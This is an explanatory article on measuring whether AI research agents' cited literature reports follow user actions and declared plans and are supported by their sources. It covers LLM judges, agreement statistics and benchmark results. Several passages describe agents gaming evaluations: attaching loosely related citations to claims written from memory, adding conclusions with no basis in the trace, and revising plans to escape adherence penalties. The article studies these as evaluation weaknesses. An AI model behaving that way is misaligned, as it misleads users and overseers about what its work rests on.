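# Measuring whether AI-written literature reports follow their plans and are supported by their sources

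## How a research agent produces a cited report, and what can be measured

A research agent is a language-model system that takes a user's question, plans, searches for papers or web pages, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. The report is several pages long and takes some minutes to produce. Companies usually sell these systems as "deep research". OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer general-purpose ones. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, runs a free one for scientific literature called ScholarQA, which is now part of its Asta platform.

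Researchers score such reports on whether they carried out the actions the user wanted, whether the cited sources support the claims, and how good the report is overall. A claim here is a statement that someone can check against a source, and a source supports a claim when the source's text is enough to establish it. Readers cannot do much of this checking themselves. In *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2025) asked Asta ten questions about the study of science and got reports with about 74 in-text citations each, to about 26 different works. Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed usage logs in *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* and found that the median session with Asta's report tool lasts 8 minutes, including about two minutes of waiting for the report.

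Good writing doesn't show that a report's claims are supported either. *MiroEval* (MiroMind Team, 2026) scored thirteen research agents on 70 text-only tasks. Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 came second for report quality (75.7 out of 100) but eleventh for the share of its statements that web evidence supported (65.4). MiroMind's own agent ranked first overall, which is a reason to be careful with the ranking, but the gap between Kimi's two scores does not depend on which agent came first.

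### One query through ScholarQA

Ai2 published ScholarQA's code, and *Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes every step. Suppose a researcher asks how well automatic citation checks agree with human ones and wants only work since 2023.

A language model first rewrites the question as a keyword query for an index of abstracts and a fuller query for an index of passages from complete papers. In the same step, it extracts filters on year, venue and field. If the model drops a restriction such as "since 2023", the error is already visible in these queries and filters.

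The system next searches an index of 285.6 million passages from 11.7 million papers. It ranks the passages by a weighted sum of two scores, with a weight of 0.6 on similarity of meaning, which it computes from numerical representations of the texts, and 0.4 on BM25, a standard formula for keyword matches. It retrieves up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts. A second model then takes the question together with each passage, scores the passage's relevance, and keeps the best 50. The record at this point lists the passages with their scores, so an evaluator can distinguish papers the search never found from those it found and then dropped.

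For each remaining paper, a language model receives the abstract and the kept passages and copies word for word the quotes that help answer the question. The agent drops any paper with no such quotes. The quotes are the most important record for checking support, because they make up most of the source material that the writing step receives.

The outline comes after the quotes but does not depend on them. The model lists themes in a logical order, always starting with background, and chooses a paragraph or a bulleted list for each. It then assigns quotes to the sections, though a section may end up with none. The record is a set of headings with any quotes assigned to them.

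Finally, the model writes the report one section at a time from the question, the section's quotes and the sections already written. It is instructed to cite a source for each claim and to label anything that comes from its own training "LLM Memory". Ai2 added that label after trying a stricter version that wrote only from the quotes. When the search found little of use, that version discussed the quotes without answering the question. The model can also cite a paper that the search didn't return if a quote mentions it, because the system can supply that paper's abstract. In the system's first weeks online, reports averaged 2,400 words and cost about 50 cents each to produce.

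MyScholarQA, a later system that Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) present in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, adds a step before the search. It shows the user a list of actions, which are short instructions in plain language such as "add section on metrics". The user edits the list or switches items off, and the system adds the approved actions to the prompts for search, outline and writing. Some actions add search terms or narrow the search, while others change the sections or the style of explanation. The writing step also highlights the passages that relate to each action, in a different colour for each. The highlights help a reader find those passages, but they are weak evidence that the agent carried out the actions, because the model that wrote the text also chose what to highlight.

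A plan differs slightly from a list of actions. *Deep Research*, a survey of these agents by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), defines a plan as a sequence of subgoals or tool calls, P = [s₁, s₂, …, sₙ], that a model produces from the question and its context to guide later steps. ScholarQA runs through fixed stages, so its stated plan needs to include little beyond the outline. An agent that browses the web chooses many of its steps as it goes, so its actions can depart from its stated plan.

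How much of the record an outsider can get varies. Anyone who runs ScholarQA's code can save the quotes, the outline and the finished sections as separate objects. From the public Asta site, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa collected a summary of the search, the report as a structured file and a reference list. In half of their queries, the report cited more works than the search had marked as relevant, so they suspect a further, opaque selection step. The system's habit of citing papers mentioned in the quotes would produce the same pattern, but confirming that explanation would take the stored quotes as well as the counts.

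They also asked every question twice, four days apart. For one question, 21 of the 22 references appeared again in the second run; for another, 13 of 38 did. The record of one run therefore can't be used to audit the report from another, even when the question is identical.

### The report, the trace and the sources

The trace is the record of an agent's plans, searches, pages read, notes and drafts. Together with the report and the sources it permits several checks, each of which sets one text against another:

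| Question | What the evaluator examines | What it is compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Did the report do what the user asked? | the finished report | the list of actions |
| Did the agent do what it announced? | the trace | the declared plan |
| Does the source establish the claim? | a claim in the report | the text of the cited source |
| Is the report good? | the finished report | what an expert would expect it to contain |

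The same section can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose the user approved "add a section on datasets", the agent planned a search for datasets, and the report has a section under that title. The report passes on action adherence, the share of listed actions that it carries out. But the trace may show that the agent departed from the plan by never running the search. If the model then wrote the section from memory and attached a loosely related paper, the section lowers both citation recall (the share of claims needing a citation that the attached sources support) and citation precision (the share of citations that support their claims). An expert might still find that the section describes every dataset correctly.

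Opinions differ on how much the trace is worth. *TRACE* (2026) warns that scoring only final outcomes creates a "high-score illusion", because it ignores how efficient or robust the work behind the answer was. In *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) agree that process checks add information that output checks lack, but they argue that a stored log does not establish competence until someone examines it against stated criteria. They also think an evaluator who only wants to say whether the final output is correct does not need process records. Their position seems right, since an agent can run many searches and still write a bad report, or one that ignores the searches.

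*MiroEval* reports figures on that last possibility. Its judge extracts the main findings from the trace and from the report, then compares them. One score measures how fully the report covers the findings in the trace, and the other measures how far the report's conclusions can be traced back to it. On the text-only tasks, the second score was lower for all thirteen agents. The best agent got 87.0 and 63.3, and the agent with the lowest second score got 65.7 and 36.8. Some conclusions therefore have no visible origin in the trace. Either the model added them while writing or the trace is incomplete, and the score does not distinguish between these cases.

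### Language models as judges

Most of these comparisons are now made by an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score or label another system's output. Singh and colleagues, for example, give the judge a claim and an excerpt from the cited source and ask for one of three labels: attributable, contradictory, or extrapolatory, which means that the excerpt is not enough to support or contradict the claim. A script repeats this for each claim and counts the labels. To score a report's overall quality, the evaluator usually gives the judge a rubric, a list of what a good report on the question must contain or do.

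Long reports are scored by LLM judges because the alternatives are poor. All twelve benchmarks tabulated in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) use one. A research question has no single correct answer, so an evaluator cannot simply compare a report with a model text. Experts can judge reports without a model text, but they are slow. Hwang and colleagues paid five experts an average of $31 an hour to read reports in sets of three and rank them. Each set took 45 to 50 minutes, or 90 minutes when the experts also marked irrelevant passages, rated coverage and checked five to eight claims per report. The benchmark they studied, ScholarQA-CS2, has 100 test questions and compares ten systems. Ranking those thousand reports once, three at a time, would take about 250 hours, and the work would have to be repeated for every new version of a system.

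Scores depend on which model acts as judge. When Singh and colleagues replaced the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with the November version as judge, the totals of the six retrieval-based configurations in their comparison rose by between 2.7 and 6.4 points out of 100, though the order of the six did not change. Scores can also vary between runs of the same judge. OpenScholar, an earlier open-source agent, had a published total of 57.7 but scored 53.5 in Singh and colleagues' own run, a difference they attributed to variance between judge runs. ScholarQA's lead over its closest competitor in their comparison was 2.4 points. Differences that small are not reliable when the totals come from different papers or different judges.

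### Measuring agreement

Metric validation tests whether to trust a judge by comparing its automatic scores with human judgements. This produces a few statistics, which give very different impressions of the same data.

Suppose an expert and a judge each label the same 100 claims as supported or unsupported:

| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **Expert: supported** | 85 | 5 |
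| **Expert: unsupported** | 7 | 3 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of items that the judge and the expert label the same way, here 85% + 3% = 88%. Even a figure this high doesn't show that the judge is useful, because a judge that called every claim supported would agree with this expert 90% of the time.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. The expert says "supported" for 90% of claims and the judge for 92%. If they used their labels at these rates but independently of each other, they would agree on 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.08 = 83.6% of claims. Kappa is the achieved part of the possible improvement on chance:

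κ = (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) ≈ 0.27

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The judge that always says "supported" scores exactly 0.

*Macro-F1* treats the expert's labels as correct and gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. For each label, precision is the share of the judge's uses that match the expert's, and recall is the share of the expert's uses that the judge matches. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For "unsupported", precision is 3/8, recall is 3/10 and F1 is 0.33. For "supported", F1 is 0.93. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, 0.63, compared with 0.47 for the judge that always answers "supported". The low F1 for "unsupported" is the more worrying result because the check is meant to find unsupported claims.

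When experts compare two reports, they may call a tie. The way a study counts ties can change its result considerably, so two studies with different rules for ties are not reporting the same quantity. Hwang and colleagues' experts agreed with one another on 55.0% of pairs when a tie from one expert and a preference from the other counted as disagreement. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% when such cases get half credit. That figure does not quite add up, because half credit on the remaining 45% of pairs could add at most 22.5 points, for a maximum of 77.5%.

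*Kendall's tau-b* measures how closely two rankings agree, adjusting for ties. Suppose a benchmark ranks four agents A, B, C, D, while experts put A first, C second, and B and D level. Of the six possible pairs, the two rankings order four the same way (A–B, A–C, A–D and C–D) and one the opposite way (B–C), and the experts tie the last (B–D). Tau-b divides the difference between the first two counts, 4 − 1 = 3, by the square root of the product of the numbers of untied pairs in each ranking, √(6 × 5) ≈ 5.48. The result is about 0.55, on a scale from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

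The same formula can measure agreement at two levels. Instance-level agreement compares the judge with the expert report by report. System-level agreement averages the judge's scores for each system, does the same for the human judgements, and compares the averages. Suppose two agents answer ten questions, and the expert and the judge each prefer agent A's report on six of them. They agree at the system level that A is better, but they may have preferred A on different questions, and in the worst case they agree on only two of the ten.

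For ScholarQA-CS2, Hwang and colleagues found a tau-b of 0.40 between systems and 0.25 between single reports. The weaker correlation for single reports is acceptable to someone choosing which agent to use, but not to someone deciding whether to rely on a particular report or a developer who wants an agent to revise a draft until its score improves. The system-level figure is less statistically reliable, however, because it rests on six systems, which form fifteen pairs, and reversing the order of one pair changes it by about 0.13.

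## Did the report carry out the actions it was given?

Suppose a user approves n actions, and a judge sets aⱼ to 1 when the report carries out action j and to 0 when it does not. Action adherence, the share of actions carried out, is then

adherence = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

A report that carries out six of eight actions scores 0.75. The meaning of a score depends almost entirely on how the judge decides each aⱼ and how demanding the actions were.

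### Where the score comes from

The score goes back to *InFoBench* (2024), in which Qin, Song and colleagues tested how well chat models follow instructions. They split 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. One instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, five positive and five negative, each beginning with the customer's number, and then a two-sentence summary. It becomes eight questions, one of which is whether every review is a single sentence. One review of two sentences is enough for a "no". Their score, the decomposed requirements following ratio, is

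DRFR = Σᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ / Σᵢ mᵢ

where mᵢ is the number of requirements in instruction i, and rᵢⱼ is 1 if the response meets requirement j of that instruction and 0 otherwise. Since the sums run over the whole benchmark, instructions with many requirements count for more. The harder half of InFoBench contains 248 of the 500 instructions but 1,560 of the 2,250 questions, so it determines 69% of the score. When every report has the same number of actions, this pooled score equals the average of the reports' separate scores.

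Splitting an instruction into separate questions helps people agree about the response. Three experts rated five models' responses to 50 instructions, first on a scale from 1 to 5 and then question by question. Qin and colleagues converted both sets of ratings into verdicts on which of two models did better. Agreement on these verdicts, measured with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), was 0.28 for the scale and 0.53 for the questions. The order may have contributed to the gain, because the experts had already read each response before they answered the questions. When GPT-4 judged the responses, it matched the experts' majority answer on 89% of questions and cost $19, compared with $1,416 for the experts.

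Those questions were clear because one expert wrote each set and another checked that every question covered a single requirement. A language model writes MyScholarQA's actions, and nobody splits them into single requirements. The prompt for personalised actions specifies sixteen, four each for adding search terms, narrowing the search, organising the sections and writing the text. Each action is a sentence of under thirty words about something the system can do and how it might help, and it can easily contain two or three requirements.

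### How the judge reaches a verdict

Balepur and colleagues use Gemini-2.5 Flash, a fast Google model from 2025, as the judge and print its prompt in their appendix. The judge receives the user's question, one action and the full report. It returns true or false for whether the report followed the action, then gives a reason.

The prompt includes two easy examples. A report with a section on metrics follows "Include a section on metrics", while a report that covers only current trends does not follow "Discuss future directions". The prompt then requires strictness. If the action requires a section titled "X", sections on related matters under other titles do not count, and if it requires an analogy, a few related keywords do not count.

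The prompt is less clear about actions that are only partly carried out. An action fails if the report is "failing to fulfill any of its requirements", which could mean missing one requirement or missing all of them. If the action is "add a table of datasets with their sizes and licences" and the table has no licences, the action fails on the first reading but passes on the second.

Judging one action per call is expensive, but it is the right choice. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared it with judging a whole checklist at once. When GPT-4.1 reasoned before each verdict, its balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on met and on unmet criteria) was 82.2% on separate criteria and 70.4% on whole checklists. Without reasoning first, its balanced accuracy on separate criteria was 75.5%. All three figures are for difficult cases, because the study excluded every criterion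 on which four judges agreed straight away.

MyScholarQA's judge outputs its verdict before its reason, which is a questionable choice. A language model writes its output in order, so a reason given after the verdict can't improve it. The order matters less if the judge reasons before it starts its answer, which Gemini-2.5 Flash can do.

Pan and colleagues also had three judges score the same responses from one small model. The scores ranged from 55% to 80% when the judges went through the checklist in one pass without reasoning, and from 62% to 74% with the better procedure. Two judges could therefore give the same reports adherence scores of 83% and 75%.

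Judges are worse at recognising failures than successes. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for each constraint in 842 instructions and used them to test 22 judges. The best, Gemini-3-Pro, had an F1 of 0.909 on constraints that the response met and 0.681 on those it violated. People who had not taken part in the labelling scored 0.923 and 0.744. The difference is partly because only a quarter of the constraints were violated, and F1 tends to be lower for a rare label. But the best judge also trailed people by more on violations, and judges struggled most with constraints on style and social situation. Style is one of the four kinds of action that MyScholarQA proposes.

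Balepur and colleagues checked their own judge on 30 to 50 verdicts. One of the researchers labelled the examples without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with 86% of them. Even with 50 examples, the 95% confidence interval for that agreement rate is about 74% to 93%.

The composition of the sample is a bigger problem. Half of the examples were actions that the judge had passed and half were actions that it had failed, whereas in the main test it passed 83.2% of MyScholarQA's actions. The 86% is therefore an average of the judge's accuracy on passes and its accuracy on fails, and different splits have very different consequences:

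| Where the judge's errors fall | Accuracy on passes | Accuracy on fails | Implied true adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All among its fails | 100% | 72% | 0.832 + 0.168 × 0.28 ≈ 88% |
| Evenly | 86% | 86% | 0.832 × 0.86 + 0.168 × 0.14 ≈ 74% |
| All among its passes | 72% | 100% | 0.832 × 0.72 ≈ 60% |

The check is consistent with any rate from 60% to 88%, even before accounting for sampling error. A better check is now possible because Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) released 5,230 judgements in *DRACULA*, in which 19 researchers judged whether MyScholarQA's reports had carried out the actions they selected.

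### The test of six systems

The offline test used synthetic users instead of real ones. Each synthetic user was a set of at least three computer science conference papers with the same first author. For each of the 100 test questions in ScholarQA-CS2, Balepur and colleagues looked for one author whose papers were close to the topic, one at a middle distance and one far away. They measured closeness by the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the question and the papers, with cut-offs at 0.2 and 0.35. Some questions had no author at one of these distances, so the test had 291 pairs of question and user instead of 300.

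A language model then wrote a profile of each user from the papers. It produced generic actions from the question alone and personalised actions from the question and the profile. Each system had to write a report that carried out eight actions, with no user to reject bad ones.

| System | Reports scored | Action adherence |
|---|---|---|
| o3 Deep Research (OpenAI) | 10 | 93.8% |
| MyScholarQA | 291 | 83.2% |
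| OpenScholar | 291 | 82.5% |
| ScholarQA | 291 | 81.3% |
| Sonar Deep Research (Perplexity) | 291 | 75.0% |
| STORM, which writes Wikipedia-style articles | 291 | 74.4% |

Only MyScholarQA has prompts designed to use the actions. The other five systems received them at the end of the question. Unmodified ScholarQA still scored only 1.9 points below MyScholarQA. That difference is about 1.7 standard errors if we treat the 2,328 verdicts per system as independent, and all the results come from a single run, so the evidence that the redesigned prompts improve adherence is weak. The redesign may still be useful for other reasons, such as the highlights, but a ScholarQA user could get most of the adherence by pasting a list of actions into the question.

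Balepur and colleagues tested OpenAI's agent on only ten questions because those took it eight hours. Its score corresponds to carrying out 75 of 80 actions. The 95% confidence interval is about 86% to 97%, and the true uncertainty is larger because actions within one report tend to succeed or fail together. The paper also doesn't report the other systems' scores on the same ten questions. OpenAI's agent may well be the best of the six at carrying out actions, but the size of its lead is unknown.

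### What the report would have done anyway

A report can satisfy an action it was never given. For example, almost any report on how to evaluate translation systems will discuss metrics, so the action "add a section on metrics" has little effect. To interpret an adherence score, we need to know how often reports satisfy actions they weren't given.

Balepur and colleagues have the necessary data, though they collected it to assess the actions, not the reports. They call an action unique if a report written without it does not satisfy it. To measure this, they gave ScholarQA only the question and had the same judge compare its report with sixteen actions it had not seen. Of the actions that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote, 50.4% of the generic ones and 68.2% of the personalised ones were unique, so the reports satisfied the other 49.6% and 31.8% by coincidence. Across the four models they tried as action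 writers, reports satisfied 46–57% of generic actions and 28–39% of personalised ones by coincidence.

These rates belong beside the scores in the table above, and the paper does not put them there. With an even mixture of Claude's generic and personalised actions, the baseline b would be (0.496 + 0.318) / 2 ≈ 0.41. The measured adherence m can then be corrected in the same way that kappa corrects agreement for chance:

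corrected adherence = (m − b) / (1 − b)

This gives about 0.72 for MyScholarQA and 0.68 for ScholarQA. If the instructions did not undo anything the report would have done anyway, these figures estimate the share of the remaining actions that each system carried out. By this estimate, MyScholarQA missed more than a quarter of the actions it would not have carried out without instructions, compared with one in six of all actions under raw adherence. The correction is rough because the baseline comes from lists of sixteen actions, the adherence scores come from lists of eight, and the even mixture of generic and personalised actions is an assumption. The corrected figure for MyScholarQA would be 0.67 with only generic actions and 0.75 with only personalised ones.

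Each of the other systems needs its own baseline. An agent that writes longer or broader reports will satisfy more actions by coincidence, and nobody has measured how many o3 Deep Research satisfies without being given them. Its corrected score would be 0.90 with ScholarQA's baseline but 0.79 if its uninstructed reports already satisfied 70% of the actions. For a fair comparison, each system would write two reports per question, one with the actions and one without, and would be scored only on the actions that the uninstructed report failed. This requires twice as many reports, as well as repeated runs, because some actions will pass in one report and fail in another by chance.

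A baseline also helps when the judge is lenient. Such a judge wrongly passes some actions in both reports, so the difference between their scores is less inflated than either score.

### More actions, and where to put them

Balepur and colleagues varied the length of the list from 4 to 30 actions. Multiplying each adherence score by the number of actions shows what a user would get:

| Actions given | Adherence | Carried out, on average | Missed, on average |
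|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.851 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.832 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 0.812 | 9.7 | 2.3 |
| 24 | 0.788 | 18.9 | 5.1 |
| 30 | 0.777 | 23.3 | 6.7 |

When given a longer list of actions, the reports carried out more of them but also left more undone. Citation scores stayed almost level, and coverage of what a good answer should include rose from 0.901 to 0.947.

The decline is in the same direction as in other work, but smaller. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes it as a robust finding, replicated by several groups, that models comply less as the number of instructions grows. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 kept to a limit on characters per line in 99% and 97% of cases when that was the only instruction, but in 20% and 2% when they were given five more.

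MyScholarQA's adherence probably fell so little partly because a long report has room for many additions. A section on datasets does not interfere with an analogy elsewhere, whereas a limit on line length constrains every line. The coincidence rate is probably another reason, since it raises the score. After correcting for the baseline of 0.41, adherence falls from 0.75 to 0.62, rather than from 0.851 to 0.777.

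The average also doesn't show how many reports carry out the whole list. If each of eight actions succeeded independently with probability 0.832, only 0.832⁸ ≈ 23% of reports would carry out all eight. But actions probably don't succeed independently. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models with rule-based checks on up to twelve constraints at a time. With eight constraints, responses met each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. Independence would predict less than 0.1% for all eight, so the successes must cluster in certain responses. The share of complete MyScholarQA reports may likewise be well above 23%, but a user who wants every approved action done can't work it out from the average. The evaluator already has the verdicts needed to publish that share alongside adherence.

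Balepur and colleagues also tried showing the actions at different points in the process, with four actions per report:

| What each step sees | Adherence |
|---|---|
| Its own actions and those of earlier steps | 0.868 |
| All actions | 0.851 |
| Only its own actions | 0.798 |
| No separate steps: one prompt writes the whole report | 0.648 |

According to the paper's text, showing all actions at every step, as MyScholarQA does, gives the highest report quality and the highest adherence. In the paper's figures, however, adherence is highest for the incremental version, in which actions accumulate from step to step. Showing all actions scored higher than the incremental version on coverage, precision and both citation scores, so the choice is defensible on quality. The 1.7-point difference in adherence could also be due to chance, because it comes from one run with about half as many verdicts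 as the main test.

In the version that scored 0.798, an action such as "find papers on trivia questions" reaches the search step but not the writing step. The search may retrieve the right papers, but the writing model has no particular reason to use them. Passing the earlier actions on to later steps raised adherence by seven points, which suggests that carrying out a search action depends heavily on the writing model being given it. The single prompt did far worse than any of the stepwise versions. It also had the lowest coverage, at 0.803, so its reports probably contained less material in which an action could appear.

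### Actions that are easy to pass

Balepur and colleagues define adherence as following an action "at any point" in the report. This is reasonable for "add a section on datasets", because the user wanted one section, but too generous for "explain concepts with analogies". A report with six sections and a single analogy passes, although a reader would say it mostly failed to follow the request. Under InFoBench's opposite rule, one overlong hotel review fails the whole requirement. An evaluator could instead label each action as applying once or throughout, and score the second kind by the share of sections that comply. The report with one analogy would then score 1/6 instead of 1.

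Vague actions are even easier to satisfy. A report of several thousand words can hardly fail to "discuss practical implications". The judge's prompt is strictly worded, but this does not help when an action sets no definite requirement. Pan and colleagues found that judges did worse than usual on criteria about topic scope and general quality, which lack clear tests. MyScholarQA instructs the model to keep actions broad when the question is far from the user's field, so adherence could look best for the users whom the system knows least about. A developer who optimised for adherence alone would also learn to propose vague actions. The judge does not assess whether the result is detailed enough to be useful, although real users often complained that the reports lacked such detail.

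Some actions should not be carried out because they contradict the question. Balepur and colleagues had a judge look for such actions, such as "focus on summarization benchmarks" when the user asked for the best question-answering datasets. It found conflicts in 8% of Claude's generic actions and 18% of its personalised ones. If the two kinds are equally common, about 13% of all actions conflict with the question, not far below the 16.8% that MyScholarQA failed to carry out. In some of those failures, the system may have sensibly answered the question instead of following the action. A real user would probably reject conflicting actions before the report was written, so including them may make the offline score too low, even though coincidence and vagueness push it up.

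A report can also carry out every action on its list and still be wrong. *DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) scores instruction following with almost the same formula, using checklists that a model derives from the query and people verify. Across eight models and three sizes of document collection, instruction following ranged from 72% to 89% and factual accuracy from 42% to 87%. A good adherence score therefore guarantees little about accuracy. GPT-4.1 scored within two points of Gemini-2.5-Pro on instruction following (83.0% and 84.9%) but 25 points lower on accuracy (56.4% and 81.3%). However, the paper's conclusion that better instruction following does not indicate higher factual accuracy is too strong. With the smallest collection, the two scores rank the eight models almost identically, with only one of the 28 pairs reversed (a tau of 0.93).

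Search actions are the hardest to judge, and they make up half of the list that MyScholarQA's prompt requests. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) notes that the output text doesn't reveal whether an agent followed an instruction about process, such as "read each file individually". "Ignore papers on medical applications" has the same problem, because a report with no medical papers passes whether the agent filtered them out or never found any. For "Search for papers on trivia questions", the agent may run the search, find nothing suitable and leave the subject out, and the judge will mark the action as ignored. The judge would need the agent's search queries and results to tell these cases apart, but its prompt contains only the question, the action and the report.

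## Did the agent follow the plan it declared?

An evaluator who has the trace can see what the agent searched for and read, as well as what it wrote. The evaluator can therefore measure plan adherence, which is how closely the agent's recorded steps match the plan it declared. An agent that completes every step of its plan but leaves out something the user asked for can do well on plan adherence and badly on action adherence.

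### From a trace to a score

The evaluator first has to find the plan. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for this in its Goal-Plan-Action framework, which uses a separate LLM judge for each kind of failure. The plan-adherence judge looks for text labelled as a plan, treating the first such text as the original plan and later ones as revisions. If nothing has that label, the judge may use the agent's planning notes or a to-do list. If those are missing too, it must answer that it cannot find a plan. It may not infer the plan from the agent's actions, which is a sensible rule because a plan inferred that way would match the actions perfectly.

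The judge then needs steps that it can check. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tell their judge to ignore explanatory text and, where steps contain smaller steps, to count only the smallest ones. For example, the judge would count "search for reviews published since 2023" but not "get a feel for the field".

For each unit, the judge looks for evidence of completion. Oota and colleagues require a concrete action or observation, so neither a remark in the agent's reasoning nor the success of the whole task is enough. In a research trace, three opened documents are good evidence for "read the three most relevant papers". Evidence for "compare their methods" is harder to find unless the agent kept notes.

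Agents often revise their plans, so the judge also has to know which version applies at each point. Both judges compare each stretch of the trace with the latest plan. They then give the whole trace a score from 0 to 3. Oota and colleagues also report a simpler figure:

plan adherence = planned units completed / planned units

### Two judges and one research trace

The two prompts share a scale, and Oota and colleagues based theirs on the earlier one, but several of the rules differ:

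| What the agent did | Judge of Jia and colleagues | Judge of Oota and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted a planned step | always a failure, whatever the effect on the output | lowers the score if the step was important |
| Changed the order | a fault unless the agent gives a reason | not scored; a separate program checks order |
| Added a step | a deviation that the agent should explain | no fault unless it replaces or prevents a planned step |
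| Revised the plan | the new plan applies, and a 3 requires following it exactly | the new plan applies, and steps it dropped no longer count |

Suppose a user asks how well automatic citation checks agree with human ones, and the agent declares this plan:

1. Search for review articles.
2. Search for individual studies published since 2023.
3. Open the three most relevant papers.
4. Note the agreement figure in each.
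5. Go through the newest paper's reference list for studies that the searches missed.

According to the trace, the agent searched for individual studies before it searched for reviews. It opened three papers, ran an unplanned search for the definition of Cohen's kappa, noted the three figures and went through the reference list. It gave no reason for the change of order or the extra search.

This trace gets a 3 under the rules of Oota and colleagues, because there is evidence for all five steps and the extra search did not prevent any of them. It cannot get a 3 under the rules of Jia and colleagues, because the order changed without explanation. Its likely score there is 2, since the deviations are small and easy to understand, but a 1 is possible because the prompt describes the two middle scores together.

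Suppose the agent skipped the reference list, which contained nothing new. For Jia and colleagues, the omission "always counts as a failure of adherence", even though reading the list would not have changed the report. Oota and colleagues' judge would give a 2 if it considered the step important and could still give a 3 if it did not.

Each approach suits a different kind of step. Reading a paper naturally leads to unplanned searches, so penalising them makes little sense in literature research. But a skipped check should count against the agent even if it would have found nothing, because the agent couldn't have known that in advance.

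The stricter prompt is not entirely consistent. It allows a 3 when an unforeseen external event causes a deviation and the agent explicitly justifies it, but it counts every omission of a required sub-task as a failure. If a planned database is offline and the agent notes this before moving on, the judge could excuse the omission under the first rule or penalise it under the second.

### What the tests of these judges show

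Jia and colleagues tested their judges on 117 traces from Open Deep Research, an open-source agent from Hugging Face. Its manager makes a plan and passes tasks to a search agent, which plans, makes up to four tool calls and plans again. The questions came from GAIA, a benchmark with short answers, so the traces do not end in literature reports.

Earlier researchers had already marked the errors in these traces. In the half that Jia and colleagues kept for testing, 65 of the 281 errors concerned plan adherence, and 52 of those 65 were rated high-impact. The plan-adherence judge caught 58 of the 65. All six judges together caught 267 of the 281 errors, whereas a single judge with a general prompt caught at most 154. (Catching an error is easier than locating the step where it happened.)

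Only 52% of the errors that the plan-adherence judge flagged belonged to its category. The published recall, precision and accuracy together imply about 53 false alarms among the 281 known errors, which means the false alarms were mostly real errors from another category, such as choosing the wrong tool. Jia and colleagues suggest that some were real errors the original annotators had missed, but their figures fit that explanation less well. Flagging real errors from another category is less worrying than flagging errors that don't exist, but it also means that the precision figure doesn't measure how often the judge does the latter.

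The judge's scores agreed well with human ones, matching on 51 of the 59 test traces (86%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 75% to 93%) after Jia and colleagues merged the two middle scores. Cohen's kappa was 0.77. The merge makes matches more likely, since a 1 from the judge and a 2 from the human then count as a match. According to the main text, one person assigned the human scores and another verified them, which is a weaker standard than two independent scores.

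Oota and colleagues studied three open-weight models on household tasks in a text-based simulation, two sets of web tasks, and the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified. None of the tasks involved writing a report. In the main test of declared plans, a model wrote a plan and then worked step by step with the plan in view, but was free to depart from it. A program then checked whether every step it could match to an action occurred in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between.

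Most runs failed this check. On the household tasks, the programming problems and one of the two web benchmarks, between 12% and 45% of runs kept the declared structure, depending on the model. The abstract's range of 22–45% leaves out one model's 12.1% on the programming problems. On WebArena, the other web benchmark, the range was 42–68%.

Longer plans failed more often, and Oota and colleagues conclude that agents deviate more as plans grow. But a plan passes only if every step succeeds, so longer plans would fail more often even if the agent were equally reliable at each step. On Mind2Web, one of the web benchmarks, 39% of DeepSeek-V4's plans with four or five steps passed, compared with 31% of those with six or seven and 10% of those with eight to ten. A constant 80% chance of following each step would give about 37%, 23% and 13%, so the model may have followed each step about as reliably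 in long plans as in short ones. On the household tasks, Gemma-4's pass rate fell from 50% for plans with four or five steps to 5% for those with six or seven, a larger drop than constant reliability at each step would produce.

Oota and colleagues report human validation only for the order check, not for the adherence judge. Two people independently labelled 100 runs of the household tasks. They agreed on 71%, with a kappa of 0.35, and the program's kappas with them were 0.31 and 0.34. The program is about as good as a second person, but mainly because people found it hard to agree on whether a run had kept to its plan. Adherence to a literature research plan would probably be even harder to judge, since "take a mug from the countertop" is much more definite than "find the main criticisms".

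### Revised plans are easy to follow

In the research example, the agent could have avoided any penalty for skipping the reference list by first writing a new plan that omitted it. Both adherence judges would then compare the rest of the trace with the new plan. Jia and colleagues have a separate judge for plan quality, which checks whether there was a good reason to revise. Oota and colleagues' prompt exempts only a "valid revision" from a penalty but doesn't define the term.

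Their results show how much this matters. They also built versions of the agent that enforce a particular way of planning. One follows a fixed plan, one revises the remaining plan as it goes, and one splits the task into subgoals for separate workers. These are the results on the programming problems:

| Way of planning | DeepSeek-V4: adherence | DeepSeek-V4: solved | Qwen3.6: adherence | Qwen3.6: solved |
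|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 30% | 37% | 31% | 30% |
| Plan revised along the way | 100% | 40% | 100% | 24% |
| Subgoals for workers | 16% | 44% | 27% | 33% |

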